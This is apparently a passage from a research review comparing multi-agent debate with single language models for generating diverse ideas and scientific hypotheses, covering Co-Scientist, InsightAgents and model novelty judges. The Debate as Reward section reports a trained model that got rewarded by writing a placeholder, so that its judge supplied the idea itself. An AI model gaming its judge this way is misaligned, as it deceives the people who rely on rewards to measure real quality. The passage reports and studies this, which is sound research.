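In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a single agent did almost as well as a team, although it wrote one idea while the team could propose, rate and replace several. Teams often also get more detailed instructions. Suppose three agents are asked to design a study of street trees. One is told to think about soil, one about nurseries and one about people, and they talk for two rounds. They consider a wider range of ideas than a single model told only to design the study. The conversation may have caused this, but the single model also never got the three hints, and it ran once while the team ran several times.

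Published comparisons often don't settle whether a single model would do as well with the same instructions. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that *VirSci*, a simulated scientific community of agents, scored 5.24 for novelty, while *AI Scientist*, a single-agent system, scored 4.94. The two systems differ in much more than the number of agents, so the scores alone can't show that discussion made the difference.

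### The same amount of computation

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested how much of the advantage of multi-agent systems comes from computation. They gave a single agent and five kinds of multi-agent system, including debate, questions that required linking several facts. Each had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model generates while it reasons. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% over four models and two tests, and debate averaged 38.0%. Debate scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Tran and Kiela found that Gemini produces more visible reasoning over several calls than in one, even when the requested budget is the same.

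They also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that a single agent has in view, including its own reasoning, and $M$ the messages that agents pass to one another. If the messages depend on $Y$ only through $C$, then

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Passing text along can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that a single agent makes full use of what it has in view, and Tran and Kiela expect several agents to catch up when a long or cluttered text makes one agent miss things. The condition also fails if another agent runs on a different model or reads different sources, because its messages then contain knowledge that isn't in $C$. And since the inequality is about a right answer, it doesn't say how many different ideas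 a system will produce.

*CuriousTogether* (2026) divided each method's score by the number of tokens it used and found that the most efficient method depended on the task. A single agent was most efficient on two question-answering tests, but groups of agents were most efficient at writing stories, especially groups in which every agent was "curious". This counts against the view that extra computation explains every gain. However, a score per token doesn't show what the single agent would have written with the group's full budget.

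### The same perspectives

In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of instructions using 300 open-ended questions, such as how to make a bicycle safer, what connects a ladder with a song, and what would change if no one could lie. For each question, a model first listed 2, 4, 8 or 16 perspectives, each a word or short phrase. For a question about people reading minds, the list included ethical implications, psychological impacts and political power.

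The model then wrote a one-sentence answer for each perspective, using one of three methods. Let $x$ be the question and general instructions, $a_1, \dots, a_k$ the perspectives and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ the answers.

- In one pass, a single call receives all the perspectives and writes all the answers: $(r_1, \dots, r_k) = M(x, a_1, \dots, a_k)$.
- In sequence, each call receives one perspective and the answers so far: $r_i = M(x, a_i, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$. This is how a chain of agents works.
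- In parallel, separate instances each receive one perspective and nothing from the others: $r_i = M(x, a_i)$.

Each method ran for four rounds. From round 2, every call also received all the answers from earlier rounds. The table gives the average Vendi score of the sixteen answers in a round. The maximum possible score is 16.

| Model | One pass, round 1 | Sequence, round 1 | Parallel, round 1 | One pass, round 2 | Sequence, round 2 | Parallel, round 2 |
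|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.67 | 4.75 | 4.20 | 7.54 | 5.29 | 5.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.40 | 5.51 | 4.17 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.66 | 6.38 | 5.24 | 8.33 | 6.32 | 6.05 |

One pass gave the widest range with all three models, and two other embeddings produced the same ranking. Later rounds changed little. The advantage of one pass grew with the number of perspectives. With only two perspectives, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1.66 in one pass, 1.57 in sequence and 1.53 in parallel, and Gemini's first-round scores for one pass and sequence were tied.

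Cui and colleagues also tried methods between one pass and fully parallel, and found that the range of answers narrowed steadily as the same work was divided among more instances. The first-round score was 6.39 when two instances of GPT-4.1-mini wrote eight answers each, 6.01 with four instances, 5.35 with eight and 4.20 with sixteen.

Separate calls did worse than the single pass and also cost more. With sixteen perspectives, the parallel method cost about 8.5 times as much as one pass, and the sequence about 12.1 times, assuming that an output token costs four times as much as an input token. Most of the extra cost was for input, because each of the sixteen calls takes in the instructions and earlier answers again. With two perspectives, these methods cost only 1.6 and 1.7 times as much as one pass.

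Cui and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the fact that parallel instances can't see one another's answers. This doesn't explain why a single pass also beat sequential calls, each of which sees the earlier answers. They hypothesize that a single pass did better there because models have learned from lists written by people that each item should add something new.

A simpler explanation is that the instructions differed slightly. The prompt for the single pass lists all sixteen perspectives, while the prompt for each separate call contains only one. An agent assigned politics might therefore drift into ethics, even though another agent has that topic. Giving every agent the full list, with its own perspective marked, would test this.

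The wider range might also have come with lower quality. GPT-4o screened about 210,000 answers from the one-pass and parallel methods for plain logical errors and flagged only 74, four fifths of them from the parallel method. Cui and colleagues conclude that writing many answers at once does not measurably harm their logic. But the screening probably missed most errors. Two people read the flagged answers and a random sample of 326 that GPT-4o had passed, and agreed on four errors in that sample. At that rate, GPT-4o would have missed more than 2,000 errors in the full set, although four cases allow only a rough estimate. Nobody rated how useful or original the answers were.

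This experiment also leaves out much of what defines a debate. The agents see earlier answers, but they don't criticise them, defend their own or choose a winner. The experiment shows that giving each perspective to a separate agent doesn't widen the range of answers, but it doesn't test whether criticism would. The Vendi scores also measure the range only within a run. A model that writes sixteen varied answers in one pass might write nearly the same sixteen the next time.

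### One long list or many fresh starts

A study by Terwiesch and colleagues provides some evidence about separate sessions. They had GPT-4o suggest products for American college students that could sell for under $50. The model wrote twenty lists of 100 ideas, and the researchers drew 100 ideas at random from them. They compared the mean pairwise distance between ideas in this set with that in sets of 100 ideas produced in other ways.

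| Source of the ideas | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, a different persona for each list | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, drafts ten ideas, then makes them bolder and more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary lists | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, makes each existing idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

Separate sessions that each produced one idea had by far the narrowest range. Avoiding repeats within a list can't fully explain the difference, because a random draw takes about five ideas from each of the twenty lists, and nearly all the pairs behind the figure of 0.679 therefore come from different lists. Writing a long list seems to take the model past the idea it would usually propose first. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that first ideas vary little between sessions of the same model.

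Separate answers are the right control for measuring what an exchange adds, but a single model can do better than that. To find out whether debate is worth the computation it takes, an experimenter also needs to test a single model that is given the same perspectives and asked to list different ideas.

The agent that made ideas bolder also narrowed their range, which Terwiesch and colleagues had not expected. Many of its ideas had similar features, particularly scents. Its prompt included an instruction to make each idea bolder but none to make it different from the others, and the model made ideas bolder in much the same way each time. Drafting ten ideas and then making them both bolder and more different from one another produced a slightly wider range than ordinary lists did.

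Pooling ideas from four vendors' models brought the distance to 0.763, close to the students' level. But GPT-4 Turbo, one of the four, reached 0.756 alone, so pooling added little to a well-chosen single model. Enlarging GPT-4o's pool from 100 ideas to 1,000 reduced the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest one in the pool from 0.546 to 0.478, and the average was still falling at 1,000. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. A single model can cover more of the ideas people have by generating more of its own, though some remain hard to match.

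### Exchanges inside one model's reasoning

A single reasoning model may already do some of what a debate does. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with related models that had no reasoning training, using 8,262 problems. A model judge searched the text each model wrote before answering for signs of conversation, such as posing a question and then answering it, or switching to another point of view.

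After adjustment for length, the share of texts with questions and answers was 35 percentage points higher for R1 than for its counterpart, and 46 points higher for QwQ. Shifts of perspective were 21 points more common for R1 and 38 points more common for QwQ. When R1 reworded the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge identified seven perspectives in its text. From one, R1 suggested new phrasings, and from another it objected that "deep-seated" added something that wasn't in the original. The counterpart's text had only one perspective.

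Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought". They tested their judge on human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. The test shows that the judge can separate different people's voices, but it can't show whether a model's reasoning contains separate points of view or is one process that often corrects itself.

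Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation improves reasoning by strengthening an internal feature of a small model trained to imitate R1. The feature is active on words such as "Oh!", which mark surprise in conversation. On puzzles that involve combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model also questioned itself, changed perspective and checked its results more often. But strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a non-conversational one. Most of the gain therefore came from something particular to the surprise feature, perhaps the checking it prompted.

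Training gave more direct evidence that conversation helps. Small models first learned from solutions written as either dialogues or monologues, then practised the puzzles with rewards for correct, properly formatted answers. After 150 steps, a Llama model trained first on dialogues solved about 40% of the puzzles, while one trained first on monologues solved about 18%. A Qwen model that skipped the first stage developed conversational habits by itself and eventually caught up with the version trained on dialogues.

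If reasoning models already question and correct themselves, a debate between them partly duplicates work that each agent does alone. Hu and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the weak effect of discussion format on o3's creativity scores. If this is right, separate agents would be most useful for adding what one model lacks when it reasons alone, such as another model's knowledge, different source material, or an answer written without seeing the others.

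However, Kim and colleagues measured accuracy, and several perspectives that lead to one answer don't widen the range of ideas across sessions. The reasoning model that Deng and colleagues tested proposed almost the same product in every session. Of the models Terwiesch and colleagues compared, the reasoning model o3-mini had the narrowest range and kept suggesting desk organisers. But DeepSeek-R1 had a wider range (0.752) than DeepSeek-V3 (0.700), its counterpart without reasoning training, so reasoning doesn't always narrow the range.

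### Why reading other answers can widen or narrow the range

In Cui and colleagues' experiment, agents working in parallel gave more varied answers once they could read answers from earlier rounds. In Nguyen and colleagues' ordinary debates, the agents' answers became more alike. A likely reason is that the prompts told the agents to do opposite things with what they read. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which varied that instruction alone.

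Cui and colleagues told agents to introduce new ideas and avoid repeating earlier answers. Nguyen and colleagues told them to combine the best elements of the other ideas. Chen and colleagues told collaborators in their led teams to build on others' ideas and work towards a strong proposal. If agents planning street trees read a proposal for a soil survey and must avoid repeating it, they have to propose something else, whereas the survey is likely to end up in every plan if they must combine what they read.

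The rise in the first experiment probably came from including the earlier answers in the prompt with an instruction to avoid them, rather than merely from having a second try. A model keeps nothing between calls, so repeating the same prompt without those answers would on average give the same range as before. The gain was limited, perhaps because all sixteen agents avoid the same old answers but can still choose the same replacement.

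The two experiments also differ in other ways. Cui and colleagues' agents kept their assigned perspectives, which may have stopped them from converging, and wrote a new sentence each round instead of revising a full answer. Chen and colleagues reported narrowing across runs, which Cui and colleagues didn't measure. That difference can't explain the contrast with Nguyen and colleagues, however, because they also saw narrowing within a run.

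The goal of the task may also matter. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave teams optimisation problems in which a program scores each solution. When agents read one another's complete solutions, their solutions became more alike within one round, with the average distance between them falling from 0.315 to 0.229. Compared with working separately, debate raised the score of single-model teams by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 but lowered that of mixed-model teams by 0.078. Staying close to a good solution is a reasonable strategy when only one strong solution counts. Ann and colleagues caution that the effect may not be the same in open-ended writing.

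The instruction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because what agents read also matters. Creative-MAD produced a wider range of answers when agents read the answers least like their own than when they read the most similar ones. A direct test would have some agents read other answers and some not, and would tell half of each group to be different and half to produce the best single proposal. If the instruction determines the effect of reading, then reading should widen the range for agents told to be different and narrow it for the others. If reading narrows the range by itself, it should do so under both instructions.

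## Scientific systems that use debate to propose and rank hypotheses

Systems built for working scientists seldom rely on debate alone. They combine it with literature searches, reviews and a way of choosing the best hypotheses, so the debate may have contributed little to a good hypothesis from such a system. Google's Co-Scientist is the best-known example. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it turns a research goal into a ranked list of hypotheses and reports laboratory tests of some of them.

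### How Co-Scientist works

In the published tests, all of Co-Scientist's agents ran on Gemini 2.0, so the system did not mix models. A supervisor agent chooses which of the other agents runs next.

The generation agent can produce a hypothesis in several ways. It can search the web and build on the papers it finds, or chain intermediate assumptions that, if true, would lead to a discovery. It can also simulate a scientific debate, in which imagined experts discuss the goal over several turns to refine a hypothesis. This is closer to one model playing every role than to a debate between separate agents.

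A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick first review discards flawed or familiar ideas, and a fuller one searches the literature. Another review splits the hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one. It does not examine the field's assumptions, and a reviewer that checks the hypothesis's assumptions against published work may reject an idea precisely because it departs from the field's. The default criteria do, however, allow a hypothesis to contradict earlier literature if it states and justifies the contradiction.

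A ranking agent then runs a tournament among the hypotheses, and an evolution agent writes new ones based on the leaders. It may simplify a leading hypothesis, combine several, or write one that departs from them. The old hypotheses stay in the tournament and compete with the new ones. Agent C's watering study, which disappeared from the street-tree debate when C revised its answer, would have stayed in Co-Scientist's pool, though perhaps near the bottom.

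A proximity agent scores how similar the hypotheses are, which helps the system remove duplicates and show the user a range of ideas. A meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds the summary to the other agents' prompts, so the system can avoid earlier faults in later hypotheses without retraining the model.

### One match in the tournament

The ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time and keeps score with Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

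$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating.

Every new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with a rating of 1200. Suppose the study of street works has just entered and is matched against a soil survey rated 1300. The study's expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{0.25})$, or about 0.36. With $K = 32$, a common choice in chess, a win would raise the study's rating by $32 \times 0.64$, to about 1220, and lower the soil survey's to about 1280. A loss would lower the study's rating by only about 12 points, because a loss was already the more likely result.

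The system uses a simulated debate over several turns to decide matches between top-ranked hypotheses, and a single comparison to decide the others. It favours matches between similar hypotheses and prioritises hypotheses that are new or highly rated.

### Better rankings or better hypotheses?

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether debate improves the ranking agent's judgments. They gave it pairs of ideas, one of which was correct, and compared a prompt that asks directly for a verdict with one that simulates a debate first. In 2,000 matches between ideas of any rating, the two prompts did equally well with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the debate prompt did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 1,800 matches between highly rated ideas, the debate prompt did better with both models.

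The debate prompt also reduced position bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the two ideas, Gemini 2.0 Flash with the plain prompt tended to favour whichever came second, and the debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. But debating also makes the model write more before it decides. The researchers didn't test a third prompt that asked for equally long reasoning without debate, so we can't tell whether the exchange of arguments made the difference.

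The evidence that debate generates better hypotheses is much weaker. Gottweis and colleagues calculated how much each generation strategy contributed to correct hypotheses. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, they highlight the strategies labelled "focus areas" (13.8%) and "generate prompt" (13.0%), but not simulated debate. Even a large share would not show that a strategy works well, because the system may use it more often than others. A direct test would be to turn off debate in the generation agent and keep everything else the same.

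The study also does not measure whether debate makes the hypotheses more varied. Gottweis and colleagues say that the proximity agent ensures a diverse exploration, because hypotheses it scored as similar also had similar quality scores. That result supports using the agent to group related ideas, but a system can group its ideas accurately even if it has only a few.

Rewriting hypotheses helped somewhat. On 134 GPQA questions where a rewritten answer ranked highest, 75.4% of the best rewritten answers were correct, compared with 70.9% of the best original ones. The difference is about six questions, with a 95% confidence interval of -2 to +11 percentage points. In a second test, the system tried to rediscover hypotheses from 200 recent biology papers without access to the papers. Rewriting raised the average quality of the best hypothesis from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, with a confidence interval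 for the gain of 0.05 to 1.7 points.

Web search made a far larger difference to reviews. The reflection agent rated the novelty of the published hypotheses from those 200 papers at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Debate among agents with the same gap in knowledge could hardly have corrected that error.

### Expert ratings and laboratory tests

Seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 difficult research goals. For 11 of these goals, they compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three single models, without knowing which system had produced which output. Co-Scientist received the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4. It also received the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5).

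The lead in rank is tiny. Four equally good systems would each average 2.5, and with 11 problems, chance typically moves an average rank by about 0.34. Co-Scientist also used far more computation than its rivals. Gottweis and colleagues note that two newer reasoning models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1, were competitive in its tournament with much less computation.

Laboratory tests can check Co-Scientist's hypotheses without relying on anyone's opinion of them. For the first set of tests, Co-Scientist searched for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and oncologists picked five from its 30 top-ranked candidates. Three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients, so trying it was not a new idea, although Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment.

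The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, inhibited cell growth. The table shows how much KIRA6 was needed to halve the viability of each kind of cell, so a lower figure means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
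| TK6, not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the first result, because KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive as the non-leukaemia cells. However, Co-Scientist's written proposal had named MOLM-13 as its target and predicted that cells with that line's mutation would be especially sensitive. The system had picked a drug worth testing, but MOLM-13 was the least sensitive of the five, which contradicted the system's main prediction about where the drug would work.

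Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Five had a clearly greater combined effect than expected in MOLM-13 cells, three in KG-1a cells, and two in both.

Co-Scientist proposed drug targets for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, from among the proteins that control which genes are active. Experts selected the three top-ranked targets. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced fibrosis in miniature livers grown from human cells, without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, was already approved as a cancer treatment.

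These results show that the system can propose ideas worth testing. How much debate contributed is unclear, because the researchers didn't run the same experiments on candidates from a single model or from a version of the system without debate. Experts also chose which candidates to test, so their choices may partly explain the results.

### The gene-transfer case

Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns how genes spread between bacteria. Phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, typically have a shell that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can build their own shells and travel from cell to cell, sometimes carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. Biologists had found cf-PICIs in many species and wanted to know how they got there, since a given tail attaches only to certain bacteria.

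A group at Imperial College London had found through experiments how cf-PICIs come to exist across species, but had not yet published the result. The researchers gave Co-Scientist what Gottweis and colleagues call minimal background information and asked it the same question. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages and so reach a wider range of hosts, which matched the group's main finding.

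However, a 2023 paper from the same group had already reported that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the researchers had supplied this paper to Co-Scientist, and the magazine concluded that the system had everything it needed to find the answer. José Penadés, one of the group's leaders, told the magazine that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system put them together.

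Shahhosseini and colleagues say multi-agent systems promote critical thinking, analogy and out-of-the-box problem solving, which they call "hallmarks of transformational creativity". The gene-transfer answer looks like an example of such problem solving. But if the system combined pieces of published work, the answer shows what Boden calls combinational creativity, which can still produce an important discovery.

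The case that the system departed from an assumption is stronger. In 2023 the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages in the same cell. They later found that its shells can leave the cell and pick up tails outside, including tails from phages of other species. The system considered many kinds of tail, so it was not limited by the assumption that had held the researchers back. Its agents may have questioned that assumption, or it may never have come up. A record of an agent stating the assumption and arguing against it would support the claim that debate challenges assumptions.

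### Simulated teams and experts built from papers

VirSci (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simulates a scientific community in which agents with the profiles of real researchers choose a topic together and criticise one another's ideas. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, cites VirSci's finding that agents collaborating in this way produced more novel ideas than a solo agent. A solo agent has only one profile, though, so the difference may come from the variety of profiles as well as from the discussion.

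Ma and colleagues built InsightAgents, a system whose agents are based on lines of research instead of people. It starts from one paper on the topic, adds related papers over three rounds of searching, and links them in a network. A language model then extracts three insights, each describing how one line of research developed and what it has left unresolved. Each of three expert agents receives one insight with the findings and abstracts behind it.

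The experts each propose a research problem and rank the proposals without knowing who wrote them. A moderator writes the winning problem and the experts' suggestions into a shared draft. A critic sees this draft and a summary of the latest discussion, but not the full debate, and the experts revise in response. After three rounds, the moderator writes one final proposal.

In one debate about chatbots that remember their users, an expert suggested an "influence budget" to limit how much an uncertain memory could affect a reply. Another objected that the limit should also depend on whether the memory was out of date. Together, the experts turned a vague idea into four defined levels of influence, but everyone kept the premise that the system should store memories and regulate their use.

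On the 100 topics, both model judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked InsightAgents first for novelty, significance and expected effectiveness. AI Scientist-v2, which doesn't use debate, came first for feasibility. Two researchers ranked proposals on ten of the topics and produced a similar overall order, although they fully agreed with each other in only 44% of comparisons. Most of their disagreements involved ties rather than opposite preferences.

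Ma and colleagues also compared three reduced versions of the system with the full version on 30 topics. The first gave the experts paper abstracts without the insights. The second had the model write insights from its own knowledge, without retrieving papers. The third gave all three insights to a single agent, which wrote, reviewed and revised a proposal in one response. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each reduced version won, counting a tie as half a win, so 50 means no difference.

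| Removed part | Novelty | Significance | Feasibility | Clarity | Effectiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 47.3 |
| Retrieved papers | 43.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
| Debate | 19.2 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 42.5 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

This result is stronger evidence for debate than anything in the Co-Scientist ablations, because the single agent received the same insights as the team. Removing the insights or the linked papers made little difference to the average, although the paper presents expertise from linked papers as the system's key feature.

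But the single agent had one response and a final rewrite, while the full system made many calls. In the debate rounds alone, the experts wrote nine contributions, and the moderator and critic kept improving the draft. A single agent that revised its proposal over as many calls, with a separate critic, might have closed much of the gap. Only one model judged this comparison, and it rated novelty by reading the proposals.

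The experts brought different material to the debate. Of 300 pairs of experts, 289 shared no supporting papers. Yet only 67 of the 100 final proposals cited evidence from at least two experts as work the proposal built on. In the other third, the moderator may have settled on one expert's line of research. Each topic had only one final proposal, so the experiment can't show whether repeated runs would produce different ones.

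### When the debate trains the generator

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) used debating agents only to judge ideas. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, proposed the ideas, and the researchers used the agents' verdicts to train it. The trained model then proposes ideas without any debate, which takes much less compute.

The training data came from papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences. A language model extracted the research question from each paper and left out the solution. Qwen wrote eight ideas for each question, and the judges compared each idea with the paper's abstract. An idea received a reward of 1 if its method matched the paper's core contribution and 0 otherwise. Training then made rewarded ideas more probable.

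A model trained this way can learn to fool its judge instead of improving its ideas. In one early version, Qwen wrote an unfinished phrase such as "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea while it reasoned, found that the idea it had supplied matched the paper, and rewarded Qwen.

Salimi and colleagues looked for a judge that would rarely reward a bad answer. They started with four roles. A moderator kept the discussion to methods, an analyst broke the idea and the abstract into components, a critic attacked the analyst's reasoning, and an evaluator read the debate and gave the verdict. They tested combinations of these roles on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. In the table, precision is the percentage of accepted ideas that really matched, and recall is the percentage of real matches that the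 judge accepted.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no debate | 85 | 49 |
| Four roles without the analyst | 78.0 | – |
| Four roles without the critic | 89.7 | 32.2 |
| Four roles without the moderator | 97.7 | 20.5 |
| Four roles without the evaluator | 100 | 3.3 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 100 | 30.0 |
| Three analysts and an evaluator | 96.2 | 37.2 |

The analyst mattered most for precision. Without the evaluator, the judge accepted almost nothing. The critic contributed little, and adding another analyst and critic made the judge reject more good matches. Salimi and colleagues chose two analysts and an evaluator because a wrong reward does more harm in training than a missed one.

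The judge's perfect precision is uncertain because it rests on few accepted ideas. Salimi and colleagues report that the judge was right on 78% of the 177 ideas, which implies that about 56 were real matches and that the judge accepted only about 17. A judge that was wrong about one accepted idea in ten would still get all 17 right about one time in six. The researchers also used the same 177 ideas to choose among more than fifty prompts, which favours a judge that happens to suit those ideas.

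Debate may not have produced the gain in precision. A designer could also raise precision and lower recall by asking two separate instances of any judge, without debate, and giving a reward only if both agreed.

Experts then rated ideas for 30 open questions from doctoral students. The trained model scored higher than the same model before training on novelty (3.43 out of 5 versus 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 versus 2.93), but slightly lower on feasibility (3.13 versus 3.29). However, the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it ranked as most novel, so part of its lead may come from that selection.

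Salimi and colleagues rewarded the model for matching a published idea because they consider language models better at recognising similarity than novelty. An excellent idea that differed from the paper received no reward. This may teach a model what good research looks like, but it does not encourage it to propose ideas that reviewers have not yet accepted. They acknowledge that the reward might favour proposals similar to well-known work over "paradigm-shifting creativity".

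### Does a tournament amplify its judge's mistakes?

Ding and colleagues object that a tournament adds no information about whether a hypothesis is true. The debates, reviews and ratings all come from language models, so the tournament amplifies whatever the judge rewards. If the judge favors confident prose or familiar forms of argument, more matches will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

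A simple model shows how far this objection goes. Let $q$ be the quality of a hypothesis and $b$ the extra appeal it has to the judge for other reasons, both measured from their averages. The judge responds to the sum $s = q + b$. Many matches reduce the random error in $s$, but they never separate $q$ from $b$. If the two are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, the expected quality of a hypothesis with score $s$ is

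$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2}\, s$$

If quality ($q$) and irrelevant appeal ($b$) vary equally, half of the winner's apparent lead comes from quality, so a biased tournament can still be much better than choosing at random. The bias becomes more dangerous when agents rewrite the winners in response to the judge's criticisms, because rewriting may increase $b$ faster than $q$.

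Co-Scientist does this kind of rewriting. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of its best hypotheses rose steadily as it worked, and Gottweis and colleagues interpret the rise as an improvement in quality. It could also mean that the system was getting better at producing hypotheses that its own judge rates highly.

The best reply to Ding and colleagues is evidence from outside the tournament. On GPQA, answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. Gottweis and colleagues also checked how often Gemini answered the same questions correctly by itself, because easy questions could have produced the same pattern. The judge therefore tended to prefer correct answers on hard science questions. The laboratory results provide outside evidence for real hypotheses, and Ding and colleagues recognise them as a rare case of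 such confirmation.

Neither kind of evidence fully answers the objection. A judge can often work out the answer to an exam question, but not the result of an experiment nobody has done. In the test based on recent biology papers, a correct hypothesis received a higher review score than an incorrect one only about 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Guidance from the meta-review agent raised this to about 60%. The laboratory tests covered only candidates near the top of the ranking that experts had also approved. If researchers also tested some low-ranked hypotheses, without knowing which were which, they could see whether the tournament picks the ideas that work.

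## How to tell whether a hypothesis is new

Suppose a debate about street trees ends with the hypothesis that many trees recorded as dying young were healthy until workers removed them to lay cables. No agent had proposed this in an earlier run, so it is new to the system. Three forestry researchers read it without knowing its source, and none has seen the idea before, so it is new to the raters. Someone then finds a ten-year-old paper that tested the same hypothesis in another city, so it is not new to the literature. That paper compared removal dates with permits for street works and found no connection, so the hypothesis may also be wrong here.

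Most published novelty scores for ideas from debate measure whether an idea seemed new to a rater. They don't show whether anyone had already published it or whether it was right.

### Model judges

The easiest method is to give a language model an idea, sometimes with related papers, and ask it to score the idea or choose between two. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tested seven models on 277 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers had scored novelty. The scores ran from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). None of the models correctly scored any of the 15 ideas rated 1. The best models were off by 0.93 points on average, which is worse than the 0.86 that would result from giving every idea a 3. Yet the models' written reasons closely resembled the reviewers', so a sensible explanation doesn't show that the score is right. *Think-Probe-Respond*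 (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, also avoid extreme scores on these ideas.

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, kept the ideas the same and changed the judge's instructions. They chose ICLR 2026 submissions whose reviewers agreed about originality. The novel ones were accepted papers from the top tenth of their area, and the others were rejected papers from the bottom tenth. For a second test, they paired the novel papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single attempt, and assumed that the model's ideas were less novel. An expert checked 30 of these pairs and agreed every time.

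One prompt stated that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, while another only asked which idea was novel. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, leaving out the reviewers lowered accuracy on the second test by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed the verdict on 55.8% of pairs. Two different verdicts on one pair can't both be right, so the judge is unreliable even if the assumption about Claude's ideas is wrong. Longer reasoning and access to related papers helped only some judges, and not by much.

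Comparisons between systems are just as unreliable. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A shift that large could reduce debate's share of wins from 60% to 31%.

Some judges did much better. Claude Opus 4.6, judging one idea at a time, scored about 89 out of 100 on the second test. But the novel papers also had the best reviews overall, so a judge could score well by recognising good work rather than novelty. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found one system doing this. It used retrieved related work to rate papers, and its ratings correlated at 0.69 with ICLR reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When the system received a random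 paper's related work instead, the correlation was still 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared.

Model judges may also favour model-written text. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that model judges preferred research questions written by models to questions from published papers, while experts preferred the published ones. This bias may partly cancel out when a study compares debate with a single model, since models wrote the ideas on both sides, but it won't if debate makes the wording more appealing to the judge.

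### Blind expert ratings

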